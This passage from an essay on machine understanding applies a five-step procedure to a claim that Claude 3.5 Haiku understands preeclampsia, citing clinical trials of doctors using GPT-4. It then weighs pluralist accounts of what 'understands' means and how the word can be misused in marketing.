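Chen and colleagues also offer a five-step procedure for evaluating claims about understanding. One such claim is that Claude 3.5 Haiku understands preeclampsia. The evidence is the experiment in which the model suggested asking a pregnant patient about visual disturbances but changed its suggestion when researchers suppressed its preeclampsia feature.

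1. **Specify the system.** It is the trained model, answering without a doctor, a search engine or any other tool.
2. **Specify the target.** "Preeclampsia" could mean its causes, its treatment or how to recognise it. The experiment concerned only recognising it and knowing its other signs.
3. **Choose the notion of understanding.** Here it is a model-based account, with no requirement about history or experience.
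4. **Match the claim to the evidence.** In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the experiment is evidence that suitable circuitry was present, recruited and in control. But it covered one patient, so it provides little evidence about the range of cases in which this holds.
5. **Make the claim.** On a model-based account, Claude 3.5 Haiku understood how this patient's symptoms were connected with other signs of preeclampsia.

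That is much narrower than the original claim, and different choices at the third step would require different evidence. On an ability-based account, one good answer shows very little, so testers would need to try many patient cases, including some with unusual symptoms. Under an etiology-based requirement, they would have to decide whether learning from texts by people who have seen preeclampsia connects the system closely enough to the condition.

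Evidence that a model understands a disease is poor evidence about how well a doctor will do with the model's help. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case independently, and the AI then produced a synthesis. Doctors who worked this way were 82–85% accurate, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources.

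The procedure doesn't help anyone choose an account at the third step, so two people can follow all five steps correctly and reach opposite verdicts, although they will be able to see why.

### Accepting more than one kind of understanding

Pluralists are happy with that result because they think "understands" has several legitimate senses, and a system can understand something in one sense but not in another. Chen and colleagues don't commit to this view, but they show how developers could apply it by asking different questions at different stages. When collecting data, developers might ask whether synthetic examples weaken the link to real patients. When evaluating the system, they might ask whether it represents the disease as intended and copes with unusual cases.

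One objection to pluralism is that it avoids the question. Someone who asks whether a chatbot understands them wants a single answer, not a list of senses in which it does and doesn't.

Sometimes listing a word's different uses is enough to explain it. A tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook, and once we know this, there is nothing left to discover about whether it is *really* a fruit. But sometimes the things a word refers to turn out to share something more basic. People once identified water by its look and taste, and chemists then discovered what most samples of it had in common. Structure, ability and history may similarly be signs of a single thing that cognitive scientists haven't yet identified, in which case pluralists are giving up the search too early.

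Current evidence about machines favours pluralism. In people, the properties that the three accounts describe usually occur together, so we rarely have to say which one we mean. But the taxi model has an accurate map and performs poorly on detours, and GPT-4o defined a rhyme scheme correctly but failed to follow it. A single yes or no about whether these systems understand would hide differences that matter to anyone who relies on them. Evidence that the properties usually occur together in future systems would weaken this argument.

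Pluralism is also open to abuse. A company could advertise that its AI therapist "understands you" because it scores well on a benchmark, while customers take this to mean that it has come to know them. Chen and colleagues draw a comparison with disputes over whether AI systems are fair, in which people reached different conclusions because they used conflicting definitions of fairness. A reasonable safeguard is for anyone who claims a system understands something to specify the sense they mean, and to choose it before seeing the results.
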